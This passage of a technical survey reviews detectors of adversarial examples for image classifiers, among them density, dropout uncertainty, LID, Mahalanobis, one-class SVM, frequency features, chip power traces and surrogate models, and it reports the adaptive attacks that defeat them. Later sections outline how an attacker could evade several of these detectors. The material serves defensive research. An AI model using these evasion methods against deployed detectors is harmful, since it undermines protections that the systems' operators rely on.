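Feinman and colleagues had found nearly the opposite, with density falling for 92.4% of CIFAR-10 images under C&W. The two studies used different networks, but the version of the attack probably explains much of the difference. Feinman and colleagues used the version that changes few pixels but may change each a lot, with a mean L2 distortion of 2.70. Carlini and Wagner used the L2 version, which needed an L2 distortion of only about 0.2 on an unprotected network.

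On MNIST, a perfect-knowledge attacker had to work harder. Carlini and Wagner added a penalty to their usual loss:

$$\ell_2(x') = \max\left(-\log K(x') - \epsilon,\; 0\right)$$

The attack sets $\epsilon$ to the median of $-\log K$ over the training images, so the penalty disappears only when the attacked digit has a higher density than half of the training digits. The logarithm helps the search because, for a single training image at distance $d$, the density is almost flat when $d$ is large, but its negative logarithm is $d^2/\sigma^2$, which has a useful slope at any distance. The attack first finds an ordinary adversarial example and then adjusts it until the detector accepts it.

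This raised the mean distortion from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for a person to begin to notice the change. Keeping the training data secret gave no further protection. An attacker who built a density estimate from 5% of the training data, none of which the defender had used, succeeded with the same distortion.

Dropout uncertainty was harder to evade. It detected 75% of C&W examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker was unaware of it. It still detected 60% of examples from Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack, which used the combined function $G$, because $U$ depends on probabilities, whose gradients vary too much in size for a single constant $c$ to work.

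Suppose, for example, that there are two classes and that half the runs give the target class a probability of 0.9999 while the other half give it 0.0001. $U$ is then close to 0.5, its maximum for two classes, so the detector clearly flags the input. But a probability $p$ changes at a rate of $p(1-p)$ as the gap between the logits changes, which is about 0.0001 here and 0.25 at $p = 0.5$. The search therefore has almost no slope to follow where it most needs one.

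The revised attack averages the usual C&W loss over several copies of the network and does not use $U$. If all the copies assign the target label with high confidence, a new random run will probably assign it too, so the uncertainty stays low.

The revised attack needed larger changes to the images to succeed 98% of the time. Mean distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, and about fivefold to 1.1 on CIFAR-10. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a distortion of 1.1 changes each colour value by about five levels out of 255, which people still can't see. Examples crafted on one MNIST network also fooled a separately trained one 90% of the time, and increasing the distortion to 4.23 raised that rate to 98%. Carlini and Wagner considered this detector the only one of the ten they tested that was not completely broken.

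### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Density depends on how close an input's neighbours are. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) depends on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours if the data lie along a line, quadruples it on a flat surface, and multiplies it by $2^m$ in $m$ dimensions. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, estimate the dimension from the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours:

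$$\text{LID}(x) = \frac{k}{\log(r_k/r_1) + \log(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \log(r_k/r_k)}$$

The LID estimate is about 3.5 for a point whose four nearest neighbours are at distances 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1. It is about 23 when the distances are 0.9, 0.95, 0.98 and 1, because nearly equal distances suggest that the point is part of a high-dimensional cloud. Multiplying every distance by ten changes neither estimate, but it would greatly change the density. In an illustration by Ma and colleagues, a normal point and an adversarial point have the same kernel density, 0.92, but LIDs of 1.53 and 4.36.

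Attacked images are expected to have a high local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) because natural images vary in relatively few directions, while an attack can change every pixel independently. The altered image then lies slightly off the surface that natural images occupy, and its neighbours may come from several classes.

The detector computes one LID score per layer from the distances between that layer's activations. For CIFAR-10 this gives 26 scores, because Ma and colleagues count operations such as pooling as layers. They look for each image's $k = 20$ nearest neighbours in a random batch of only 100 clean images. Attacked images never serve as neighbours, but Ma and colleagues use them to train the logistic regression and to choose $k$.

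Ma and colleagues compared LID with a detector that combines density and dropout uncertainty. The table gives the AUC for two of their five attacks.

| Dataset | Density and dropout, fast gradient | LID, fast gradient | Density and dropout, C&W | LID, C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 82.4% | 96.9% | 95.4% | 99.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 82.4% | 93.8% | 98.9% |
| SVHN | 86.9% | 97.6% | 90.7% | 97.6% |

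LID also detected attacks absent from its training set. On CIFAR-10, an LID detector trained only on fast gradient examples reached an AUC of 93.3% on C&W. Dropout uncertainty trained the same way had an AUC of 2.65% on the version of BIM that continues past the decision boundary, so it almost always ranked those attacked images as less suspicious than harmless ones.

Ma and colleagues tried to evade their own detector by adding a LID penalty to the C&W loss. The attack failed on every image when the detector used all layers, and on at least 95.7% of images when it used only one. They concluded that the penalty did not make detection harder.

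### How LID's adaptive test went wrong

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, drew a different conclusion from the same failure. Because the attack had no limit on distortion, they took its failure as a sign that the search had got stuck. They attributed this to the changing set of neighbours. The gradient describes how distances to the current $k$ neighbours change, but other training images become neighbours as the image moves, so a step that seems helpful for the old set may be useless for the new one.

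Athalye and colleagues attacked the network alone, looking for images it would misclassify with high confidence, so they didn't need to repair the gradient. Changing each colour value by at most 0.015, or about four levels out of 255, cut the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 2%. The detector passed 97% of these attacked images as clean, compared with 98% of unaltered test images, so it was hardly better than guessing. The detector's developers told Athalye and colleagues that they did not intend it as a defence.

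High confidence alone can't explain the result, so the size or pattern of the changes to the input presumably matters as well. When LID was trained on the version of BIM that runs well past the decision boundary, it detected that attack with an AUC of 99.8%, even though those examples should be confident mistakes too.

A natural remedy is to train the detector on confident examples. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, tried this with the C&W attack at five values of its confidence setting $\kappa$. The table shows the share of attacked CIFAR-10 images that their detectors detected.

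| Confidence of test examples | Trained on the same confidence | Trained on all five |
|---|---|---|
| $\kappa = 0$ | 89.2% | 44.6% |
| $\kappa = 20$ | 43.2% | 42.7% |
| $\kappa = 40$ | 40.4% | 41.7% |

Training on the exact attack left most high-confidence adversarial examples undetected, and training on a mixture halved the detection rate for the ones that were easy to detect. One possible reason is that logistic regression has a single weight for each layer's score. If attacks at different confidence levels shift those scores differently, no single set of weights suits them all. The detection rates are hard to compare with other work because Lu, Chen and Yu don't give the false positive rates.

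They also used the elastic-net attack (EAD), a relative of C&W that adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute pixel changes. Even at $\kappa = 0$, a detector trained on one version of EAD caught only 42.9% of its CIFAR-10 examples. On MNIST they crafted EAD examples on a different network and transferred them. At $\kappa = 40$ the detector caught 31% of them, and the network correctly classified fewer than 1% of those that passed, so about 68% of the transferred digits fooled both. These attackers, too, made no attempt to evade the detector.

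### Mahalanobis distance

Lee and colleagues introduced the best-known distance score in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018). For each layer $l$, the detector stores the mean activations $\mu_{l,c}$ of every class $c$ and one covariance matrix $\Sigma_l$, all computed from clean training images. An input with activations $h_l(x)$ gets the distance to the nearest class mean:

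$$M_l(x) = \min_c\; (h_l(x)-\mu_{l,c})^{\top}\, \Sigma_l^{-1}\, (h_l(x)-\mu_{l,c})$$

The inverse covariance scales each deviation relative to the usual variation in that direction. Suppose one activation has a variance of 4, another has a variance of 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated. An input that deviates by 2 in the first scores $4/4 = 1$, which is typical, while an input that deviates by 0.5 in the second scores $0.25/0.01 = 25$.

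Before computing the final distance, the detector also moves the input by a small step $\lambda$ that reduces its distance to the nearest class, because this tends to separate clean and attacked images further. The detector uses attacked images to choose $\lambda$ and to fit the logistic regression that weights the layers, but not to estimate the class means and covariance.

*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) compares the Mahalanobis detector with LID on a DenseNet, a common image network, trained on CIFAR-10. In detecting C&W attacks, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUC of 84.9% and LID had 80.3%. When the detectors were trained without C&W examples, LID's AUC fell to 68.8%, while the Mahalanobis detector's was 85.7%.

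The same paper tests simplified versions of the score. One that fits a single distribution to all the clean data, ignoring class, still reached 82.3% on C&W, and leaving out the nine directions with the most variation raised this to 83.9%. Most of the evidence of an attack therefore lies in directions along which clean activations hardly vary. Li and Li had rejected the same kind of evidence in 2016 because an informed attacker could remove it.

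Published adaptive tests support that concern, though few report figures for ordinary small-change attacks. *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection* (2020) cites earlier work in which the Mahalanobis detector remained vulnerable to an attacker with full knowledge. It suggests that distance-based detectors fail because attacked and clean images overlap in activation space.

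In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), the detector caught every attacked CIFAR-10 image when the attacker was unaware of it. When the attack included a small penalty for the detector's score, detection fell to 0%, and the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time. The images also evaded a second detector fitted on separate data, so the attacker needed to know only that a distance-based detector was in use.

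However, the changes in that experiment had an L2 distortion of about 12. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is around 55 levels out of 255 per colour value when spread evenly, far more than in the usual attacks. The result shows that an attacker who is allowed this much distortion can bring the distance down to normal without adding more. It leaves open how much distortion the same evasion adds to a barely visible attack.

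Researchers still use the detector as a baseline, as in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026). On medical scans, *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that it was less accurate and raised more false alarms than a new detector based on adding random noise. The researchers applied the Mahalanobis score to only one layer of a vision transformer because using more would have taken too much computation. They expect their own detector to resist adaptive attacks because attacks that survive noise are hard to make. The dropout retest is a reason for caution, since in 2017 averaging the loss over random copies of the network defeated that kind of randomness.

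### ENAD and one-class SVMs

The scores make different mistakes, so combining them may catch more attacks. In *Unity is strength*, Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2021) combine LID and Mahalanobis distance with a score from a one-class SVM to form ENAD (ensemble adversarial detector).

A one-class SVM learns a boundary around clean data instead of a boundary between clean and attacked data. For each layer its score is

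$$O_l(x) = \sum_{s \in S_l} \alpha_s\, k(h_l^*(x), s) - \rho,$$

where $S_l$ is the set of support vectors, all from clean images, $k$ is an RBF kernel, and $\rho$ is an offset. A low score means that the input is far from the clean data. Its main settings are the kernel's $\gamma$ and a number $\nu$ that controls how many clean training images may fall outside the boundary.

The asterisk marks a preparatory step called whitening, which subtracts the class mean and rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction:

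$$h_l^*(x) = \Lambda_l^{-1/2}\, U_l^{\top}\, (h_l(x) - \mu_{l,c})$$

$U_l$ holds the principal directions of the covariance matrix and $\Lambda_l$ the variances along them. Since $\Sigma_l = U_l \Lambda_l U_l^{\top}$, the squared length of $h_l^*(x)$ is the Mahalanobis distance to the class mean. The one-class SVM therefore works in the same rescaled space, but its boundary can be more irregular than the ellipsoid around a class mean. In one test on C&W, whitening raised the AUC from 82.6% to 90.2%.

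ENAD's logistic regression has 12 inputs, three scores for each of four layers. Clean images supply the support vectors, class means, covariances and neighbours. Attacked images help to choose $\nu$, $\gamma$, $\lambda$ and $k$ and to fit the final weights, so all three detectors use attack data.

Craighero and colleagues tested ENAD on two networks, three datasets and four attacks, which gives 24 combinations. ENAD had the highest AUC in 22. They then chose the settings and weights using only FGSM and tested on the other three attacks, which gives 18 combinations. The results below are AUCs for DenseNet.

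| Test | LID | Mahalanobis | One-class SVM | ENAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W on CIFAR-10, trained on C&W | 80.9% | 87.4% | 90.2% | 91.5% |
| C&W on CIFAR-10, trained on FGSM | 70.3% | 87.2% | 88.0% | 88.4% |
| BIM on CIFAR-100, trained on BIM | 98.1% | 99.1% | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| BIM on CIFAR-100, trained on FGSM | 31.5% | 98.1% | 95.8% | 60.3% |

ENAD's advantage depended on training with the same attack it was tested on. On unseen attacks it came first in only 7 of the 18 combinations, while the one-class SVM alone came first in 9. In the last row, LID scores that had helped against FGSM were misleading for BIM, and because the weights were fixed, ENAD scored far below two of its own components. A designer who didn't know which attacks to expect would have done better on these tests with the one-class SVM alone.

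Craighero and colleagues didn't test an adaptive attack. They expected three different scores to be hard to fool together, which is plausible but unproven. An attacker could use the logistic regression's weighted sum as the detector's output in $G$, and the Mahalanobis and one-class SVM scores both have gradients. LID's changing neighbours would interfere with the search, but confident adversarial examples have passed a LID detector even when the attack didn't use its gradient. Athalye and colleagues also note that an ensemble of defences is usually not much stronger than its strongest member.

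## SVMs on class scores, image frequencies and power traces

LID, Mahalanobis distance and ENAD all need activations from several layers. Some detectors need less data and mainly use the network's final outputs, the image itself, or the electrical power a chip draws while running the network. Their designers often report accuracies above 90%, but none of them ran an attack that searched for images that would both fool the network and evade the detector. The power detector dates from 2026, while the other results date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly involve networks that are now old.

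### An RBF SVM on all the class scores

SafetyNet rejects images whose top two class probabilities are too close together. Kwon and colleagues' detector relies entirely on the gap between the top two class scores. Uelwer, Michels and De Candido (2021), in *Learning to Detect Adversarial Examples Based on Class Scores*, argue that using only this gap discards useful information, and train an RBF SVM on all the scores. On CIFAR-10 that gives ten features per image. They compare the SVM with a threshold on the gap, which they fit to the training data instead of setting by hand.

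The table gives the accuracy of both methods. In the last two rows, half of the attacked training images come from each attack.

| Attack | VGG19, gap | VGG19, SVM | GoogLeNet, gap | GoogLeNet, SVM | ResNet18, gap | ResNet18, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 71.60% | 82.08% | 72.60% | 76.05% | 70.40% | 72.58% |
| BIM | 85.20% | 98.70% | 81.50% | 83.60% | 85.48% | 89.48% |
| C&W | 89.90% | 90.05% | 93.65% | 93.80% | 93.53% | 93.58% |
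| Boundary | 97.53% | 96.30% | 96.50% | 95.50% | 97.20% | 96.28% |
| C&W and BIM | 67.38% | 89.90% | 70.93% | 84.08% | 70.45% | 88.30% |
| Boundary and BIM | 73.45% | 95.88% | 73.60% | 84.93% | 72.73% | 90.05% |

The SVM helps most with mixtures that include BIM. A likely reason is that C&W and the boundary attack stop near the class boundary and leave a small gap, while BIM continues past it and can leave an unusually large one. Clean images then lie in between, where a single threshold can cut off only one side but an RBF boundary can enclose them from both. A threshold that caught all of one attack, none of the other and no clean images would score 75%, close to the 67% to 74% measured for these mixtures.

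The gap alone did slightly better on the boundary attack. Uelwer and colleagues suggest this is because the attack uses only the predicted label and ignores the scores. The attack also ends almost exactly on the class boundary, where the top two scores are nearly equal, so the other eight scores add little information.

The SVM's largest gain on a single attack, from 85.20% to 98.70%, was for BIM on VGG19, where BIM's distortion was unusually large. Its mean L2 distortion was 8.99, more than 36 times C&W's on the same network. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distortion of 8.99 spread evenly over the image changes each value by about 41 levels out of 255. On GoogLeNet, where BIM's mean distortion was only 0.048, the SVM's gain was about two percentage points.

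These accuracies, measured on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, do not give the false positive rate. For C&W on VGG19, it can be estimated because Uelwer and colleagues also report the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real. An accuracy of 90.05% and an F1 of 90.16% imply error rates of about 9% on one class and 11% on the other, so the false positive rate is around 10% whichever class is the clean one.

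The FGSM results also include many failed attacks. Uelwer and colleagues set the attack's strength so that it would succeed about half the time, and the networks still classified about 40% of the attacked test images correctly. A detector that flagged only the successful attacks would be about 80% accurate, so the low FGSM accuracies may understate how useful the SVM is.

### Adding the second-to-last layer

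Gorbett and Blanchard give a linear SVM both the activations of the second-to-last layer and the class probabilities, sorted from highest to lowest so that the first is always the network's confidence in its answer. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the input consists of 2,048 activations and 10 probabilities. The SVM learns to separate correctly classified images from four kinds of error: adversarial examples, corrupted images, images from unfamiliar classes, and ordinary mistakes. All the attacked images in its training set fool the network, which avoids the problem with FGSM described above.

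They say in one sentence, without giving scores, that linear SVMs generalised better than other kernels. This is plausible for features like these. The CIFAR-10 network made only 475 ordinary mistakes on the test set, so a balanced set for that kind of error has 950 images, each with 2,058 features. Unless the points line up in some special way, a flat boundary can separate 950 points in that many dimensions however they are labelled. A curved boundary therefore can't fit the training data any better, and it has more ways to misclassify new images. There is more reason to try a curved boundary with ten class scores, although Uelwer and colleagues don't report a linear SVM for comparison.

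With a separate SVM for each attack, the AUC on CIFAR-10 was between 0.98 and 1 for FGSM, PGD and two versions of C&W. Detection was harder on ImageNet, where a threshold that caught 95% of attacks also flagged 23.6% of clean images for the L2 version of C&W and 44.4% for the L-infinity version, though only 0.1% for PGD and none for FGSM. The headline AUCs for all errors together, 0.973 on CIFAR-10 and 0.957 on Tiny ImageNet, come from networks retrained to be unsure about unfamiliar images. On the ordinary networks, the same SVM reached 0.969 and 0.931.

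The activations provide information beyond the probabilities. Gorbett and Blanchard selected CIFAR-10 errors to which the network gave a probability above 0.99999, excluding PGD examples. The highest probability alone separated these errors from correct answers with an AUC of 0.513, barely better than guessing, while the SVM reached 0.922.

A single SVM used to catch every kind of error missed the PGD images. The network gave these images an average confidence of nearly 100%, compared with 80% for correctly classified ImageNet photographs, while the other kinds of error mostly had low confidence. BIM causes a similar problem for a single threshold on the gap. Gorbett and Blanchard advise using a separate model for PGD, which requires knowing in advance that the attack is coming. Unseen attacks were also harder to detect. When Gorbett and Blanchard left FGSM out of the training set, the AUC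 on FGSM fell from 0.999 to 0.822.

Gorbett and Blanchard expect an attack on the second-to-last layer to defeat their detector, and point to LOTS, an existing attack that changes an image until its activations resemble those of another image. In the published version, *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs*, they add that they don't claim robustness even to the attacks they tested if the settings change.

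### Krawtchouk features with an SVM

A detector can also look for traces of the attack in the pixels, without using the network. Natural images are mostly smooth, so most of their energy lies in low frequencies, which represent slow changes across the image. The changes an attack makes need not follow this pattern. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-Frequency Discriminability for Revealing Adversarial Perturbations*, describe this as a conjecture that many researchers accept.

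The detector measures how strongly an image resembles each of a set of reference patterns. It multiplies the image by the pattern, pixel by pixel, and adds up the products. The familiar choice is sine waves, which measure frequency precisely but extend over the whole image and so give little idea of where a change lies. Wavelets are local and locate it well but measure frequency less precisely. Wang and colleagues use Krawtchouk polynomials as a compromise. Each two-dimensional pattern is the product of two of these polynomials, $\bar K_n$ across the image and $\bar K_m$ down it. The whole numbers $n$ and $m$ set how often the pattern crosses zero, and hence its frequency. The parameters $P_x$ and $P_y$, between 0 and 1, set where in the image the crossings gather. For example, at position $z$ along a side of length $L$, the simplest one-dimensional pattern is

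$$\bar K_0(z; P, L) = \sqrt{\tbinom{L}{z} P^z (1-P)^{L-z}}.$$

With $L = 100$ and $P = 0.25$, this is a single bump centred on position 25. The next pattern, $\bar K_1$, is the same bump multiplied by a factor that changes sign at position 25, so it responds to a difference between the two sides of that position. Setting $P = 0.75$ centres both patterns on position 75.

The detector adds up the measurements in each band of similar frequencies, optionally gives more weight to the bands that differ most between clean and attacked images, and passes the sums to an SVM, which is the only part that is trained.

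On ImageNet, with equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the detector's accuracy ranged from 81% to 99% across three attacks and five networks, including two vision transformers. The recall and precision that Wang and colleagues report imply false positive rates from 1.2% (FGSM on the Swin-B transformer) to 24% (BIM on VGG-16). In a simpler test, where the attacker adds the same change to every image, the detector was about five percentage points more accurate than an earlier one that combined sine waves and wavelets.

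Wang and colleagues trained an SVM on one of six MNIST attacks and tested it on the other five. When trained on FGSM, it detected at least 98% of examples from BIM, PGD and a third iterative attack. It detected 77% from FAB, which looks for the smallest change that fools the network, and 77% from Square, a random search that uses no gradients. Whichever other attack the SVM was trained on, it detected between 77% and 79% of Square examples. MNIST's black background probably inflates the results here, as it did for Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector.

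Switching datasets between training and testing could hurt accuracy much more. A detector trained on Multi-PIE, a set of face photographs, and tested on ImageNet caught 99.9% of attacks that added the same change to every image, but it also flagged about 82% of clean photographs. It had apparently learned to classify any image more detailed than a studio photograph of a face as an attack. Training on ImageNet and testing on faces gave at least 99% accuracy.

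Harmless noise can also look like an attack. Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by adding noisy and compressed images, labelled "clean", to the training set. Even then, precision on CIFAR-10 was 86.1% when the harmless images contained salt-and-pepper noise (scattered black and white pixels) and 94.2% when they were unaltered. The researchers also expect the detector to fail on attacks that don't resemble noise, such as recolouring an object.

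### Fourier features and the strength of the attack

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues, 2021) studies how the strength of an attack affects a simpler detector of this type. The detector applies a Fourier transform to each colour channel, which splits the channel into waves, and keeps only the size of each wave. A logistic regression or a random forest, rather than an SVM, then classifies the image.

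Their main attack is AutoAttack, a standard package that runs four attacks in turn, each only on the images where the earlier ones failed. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks, uses it on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8, meaning that each colour value can change by at most 8 levels out of 255. The table also shows results for the random forest at smaller budgets. ImageNet-32 is ImageNet reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. The false positive rates follow from the F1 scores and the share of missed attacks, assuming equal numbers of clean and attacked test images.

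| Budget, out of 255 | CIFAR-10: attacks that fool the network | Missed | Clean images flagged | ImageNet-32: attacks that fool the network | Missed | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0% | 8% | 100% | 11% | 34% |
| 4 | 100% | 0.3% | 16% | 99.95% | 27% | 50% |
| 2 | 94% | 10% | 28% | 100% | 46% | 41% |
| 1 | 56% | 26% | 38% | 99.7% | 49% | 52% |

Detection gets worse quickly as the attack's budget shrinks. The energy of a change grows with the square of its size, so the same pattern has 1/64 as much energy at 1 level as at 8. On CIFAR-10 the attack also becomes much less effective at 1 level, which partly offsets the weaker detection. On ImageNet-32 the attack still fools the network almost every time at this size, and the detector does no better than chance.

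The detector mostly stayed near chance at any image size against C&W and DeepFool, which are designed to make small changes. A few results look better but come with many false alarms. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, the random forest detected 90% of C&W examples, but its F1 score of 64.2% implies that it also flagged about 90% of clean images.

Applying the Fourier transform to the network's inner layers instead of the image helped against AutoAttack. At 1 level on ImageNet-32, the random forest then missed 6% of attacks and flagged about 16% of clean images. Against C&W and DeepFool, it still performed close to chance.

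Lorenz and colleagues conclude that AutoAttack at 8 levels is a poor benchmark because a simple detector would stop it. They are right that this attack leaves obvious traces. But the budget of 8 is an upper limit, and an attacker can use less of it to avoid detection. RobustBench measures whether any change within the budget can fool the network. The detector's success against an attack that wasn't designed to avoid detection doesn't show that no such change exists.

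### AdvScan and the chip's power use

Paul and Zuzak (2026), in *AdvScan*, consider a small device that runs a network whose owner keeps its parameters secret. The user can't read the activations but can measure the device's power use with a resistor in the supply line, because the voltage across the resistor varies with the current the chip draws. The measurement covers only the last layer, where attacks were easiest to detect.

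AdvScan uses a statistical test instead of a trained classifier and needs no adversarial inputs. For each class, the user records the chip's power traces on about 100 clean inputs and picks one trace at random as a template. A filter keeps a narrow band around 26.25 MHz, the frequency of the chip's regular activity, and the user computes the correlation of each other trace with the template. The detector then correlates a new input's trace with the template for the predicted class. It raises an alarm if a t-test gives a probability below $10^{-5}$ that the correlation is typical of clean inputs.

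The statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar{x} - \mu_0}{s/\sqrt{n}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the clean correlations. The value of $n$ matters a great deal here. If $n$ were the 100 clean traces, the detector would flag any input whose correlation lay about half a standard deviation from the mean, and that would include roughly 64% of clean inputs. Paul and Zuzak report no false alarms at all, so the test presumably treats the new trace as a sample of one. It then works as a simple threshold at about 4.7 standard deviations.

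AdvScan's results are far better than those of any other detector in this section. In 318,400 tests on two microcontrollers, with networks that classify digits, CIFAR-10 images and spoken commands, it missed 40 attacks and raised no false alarms. The attacks were FGSM, PGD and three versions of C&W. Running the detector on the chip adds about 1.6 milliseconds to an inference that takes 1 millisecond. A new chip or a changed network requires new templates, and ageing hardware may too.

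The assumed attacker may know every parameter of the network, but can only send inputs and has no physical access to the device. Paul and Zuzak also tested an attacker who knows the detector's design and threshold and can see the probability the detector computes. This attacker starts with a strong attack and weakens it until the detector no longer flags the input. In 500 runs for each attack, the final input never fooled the network.

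That is a weak adaptive test, because the attacker adjusts only the strength of a standard attack and never searches for a different change that would produce a normal power trace. The test also used just one representative image from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. It shows that weakening these attacks isn't enough to evade AdvScan, which has not been shown for the Fourier detector. But an attack optimised both to fool the network and to produce a normal power trace might do much better.

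Paul and Zuzak attribute the unusual power use to unusual activations, but their evidence for this is incomplete. They altered images of 0 so that the network classified them as 6, and found that the last layer's activations were far from the average for clean 0s, but the activations for any genuine 6 would be too. They compared power use more fairly, by checking the altered digits against the template for 6, and still found a difference.

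### What an attacker would have to control

Class scores mainly reveal how confident the network is and how it ranks the wrong answers. C&W's setting $\kappa$ already controls the gap between the top two scores. To imitate the other eight as well, an attacker could take a clean image $u$ of the target class and minimise

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,\|F(x') - F(u)\|_2^2,$$

where $F$ gives all ten scores. If the scores match exactly, no kernel can separate the two images, because the SVM receives the same input for both.

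Gorbett and Blanchard's detector would require the attacker to match 2,048 activations. Doing so would also match the sorted probabilities, since the network's last layer computes them from those activations. Matching so many values may take a larger change to the image, but none of these studies measured how much larger.

Image-based detectors respond to the pattern of the change, regardless of how the network responds to it. The Krawtchouk features, as Wang and colleagues define them, are weighted sums of pixel values, so each feature rules out only one direction of change. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so with 100 features, at least 2,972 independent directions leave every feature unchanged, apart from the effects of rounding and the limits on pixel values. An attacker who knows the features can remove the part of each gradient step that would change them, much as Bryniarski and colleagues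 do with the detector's gradient.

Wang and colleagues recognise this danger and use a secret key to select features at random. Using fewer of the available features makes the choice harder to guess but lowers accuracy. They argue that the secrecy would hinder an informed attacker but don't test this claim. An obvious test would be to craft images that pass many detectors with different keys, then try them on one with an unknown key. A similar attack defeated dropout uncertainty by averaging over random copies of a network.

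The Fourier detector has a different kind of weakness, because it records the magnitude of each frequency component but not its phase. For a CIFAR-10 image, an attacker could in principle alter about 1,530 phases without changing any recorded magnitude. The attacker may not need to, given how well ordinary C&W examples already evade the detector.

Power use is the hardest of these signals for a remote attacker to compute. But if Paul and Zuzak's explanation is right, the attacker may not need to compute it, since an image that reproduces the activations of a clean example should also reproduce most of its power trace. If AdvScan withholds the answer to any input it flags, an attacker who can query the device can also see which inputs pass. That is enough information for the boundary attack, which could start from a genuine 6 that the device accepts and move towards the 0 that the attacker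 wants to disguise, keeping only the steps after which the device still answers "6". Noise in the power measurements would make some of those answers unreliable and slow the search.

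## Shallow surrogate models that repeat the network's task

A surrogate model learns the network's own task, whereas most of the detectors described so far learn to tell clean inputs from attacked ones. It is a simple classifier, such as an SVM or a decision tree, trained to give each image the same class as the network does. The detector flags an image when the two disagree or when the surrogate is unsure. Designers use attacked images only to choose settings, if at all, so the surrogate itself can't overfit to the attacks they ran.

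A surrogate can help detect an attack only if the attack affects the surrogate and the network differently. It may do so, because the attacker usually computes the change to the input from the network's gradients, but attacks made for one model can also fool another. The results on images date from 2019 to 2023 and use networks that are now old. A 2025 method applies surrogates to tabular data.

### Five models and three kinds of input

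*Detecting Adversarial Examples Using Surrogate Models* (Feldsar, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) trained five kinds of surrogate: $k$-nearest neighbours, decision trees, naive Bayes (which treats features as independent within each class), logistic regression and SVMs. It used the network's predictions as training labels, so if the network labels a training image of a cat "dog", the surrogate learns "dog" too.

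Each surrogate took as input either the raw pixels, a summary of the edge directions in each small patch of the image, or the activations that feed the network's last layer, usually reduced by PCA to between 16 and 64 numbers. On CIFAR-10, surrogates that used pixels or edges were too inaccurate to be useful, so all the CIFAR-10 results come from surrogates that used activations.

Using the activations that feed the network's last layer as a surrogate's input considerably weakens its value as a second opinion. The surrogate replaces only that last layer, and all the earlier layers have already processed the attacked image. If an attacked image of a cat produced the same activations as a genuine image of a dog, it would fool both models.

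### Three rules and a vote

Feldsar and colleagues tried three rules for raising an alarm. The prediction rule flags an image if the network and the surrogate give different classes. The confidence rule ignores the network's answer and flags the image if the surrogate's highest class probability is below a threshold. The distance rule compares all the class probabilities, $F$ from the network and $S$ from the surrogate:

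$$d(x) = \|F(x) - S(x)\|_1 = \sum_k |F_k(x) - S_k(x)|$$

The distance is 0 when the two models give identical probabilities and 2 when each gives a different class a probability of 1. On CIFAR-10, the SVM surrogate's thresholds were 1.03 for distance and 51.84% for confidence. The table applies these thresholds to three invented images of a cat, with probabilities in the order cat, dog, horse.

| Image | Network | Surrogate | Distance | Rules that flag it |
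|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.85, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.24 | none |
| Barely misclassified | 0.48, 0.51, 0.01 | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.72 | prediction |
| Confidently misclassified | 0.00, 1.00, 0.00 | 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 | 1.20 | distance, confidence |

For the second image, the distance is $0.32 + 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.72$. The surrogate still confidently predicts "cat", so only the prediction rule detects the attack. For the third image, the surrogate repeats the network's mistake, but with a probability of only 0.40, so the other two rules detect the attack.

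The prediction rule has no threshold to adjust. Its false positive rate is the share of clean images on which the surrogate and the network disagree, so the surrogate has to imitate the network well. But a perfect imitation would also repeat the network's mistakes on attacked images and never flag an attack. Feldsar and colleagues found that the most accurate surrogates weren't always the best detectors. The SVM on activations usually detected attacks best, though it wasn't the most accurate. They chose the SVM's settings by grid search and don't name its kernel.

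To make up for the weaknesses of single surrogates, Feldsar and colleagues combined several and flagged an image if at least $n$ of them flagged it. For the distance and confidence rules, each surrogate's threshold flags 5% of clean training images. If two surrogates made independent errors, requiring one flag would flag 9.75% of clean images and requiring both would flag 0.25%. Real surrogates make overlapping errors, so the team chose $n$ by measuring the ensemble's false positive rate. From the 31 possible combinations of five surrogates, they kept the one that did best on a tuning set of attacked images.

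### Results on CIFAR-10

The network was a DenseNet with 94.48% accuracy. For each attack, Feldsar and colleagues set aside 300 attacked images for tuning and 700 for testing. The detection rate covers only the attacked images that fooled the network. The last column combines the prediction and confidence rules.

| | Prediction | Distance | Confidence | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images flagged | 4.10% | 5.93% | 7.29% | 4.71% |
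| C&W | 83.59% | 68.54% | 53.50% | 84.65% |
| DeepFool | 83.04% | 68.42% | 57.31% | 83.33% |
| JSMA | 91.34% | 82.83% | 69.91% | 90.12% |
| FGSM, $\epsilon = 0.2$ | 67.13% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| PGD, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 56.23% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
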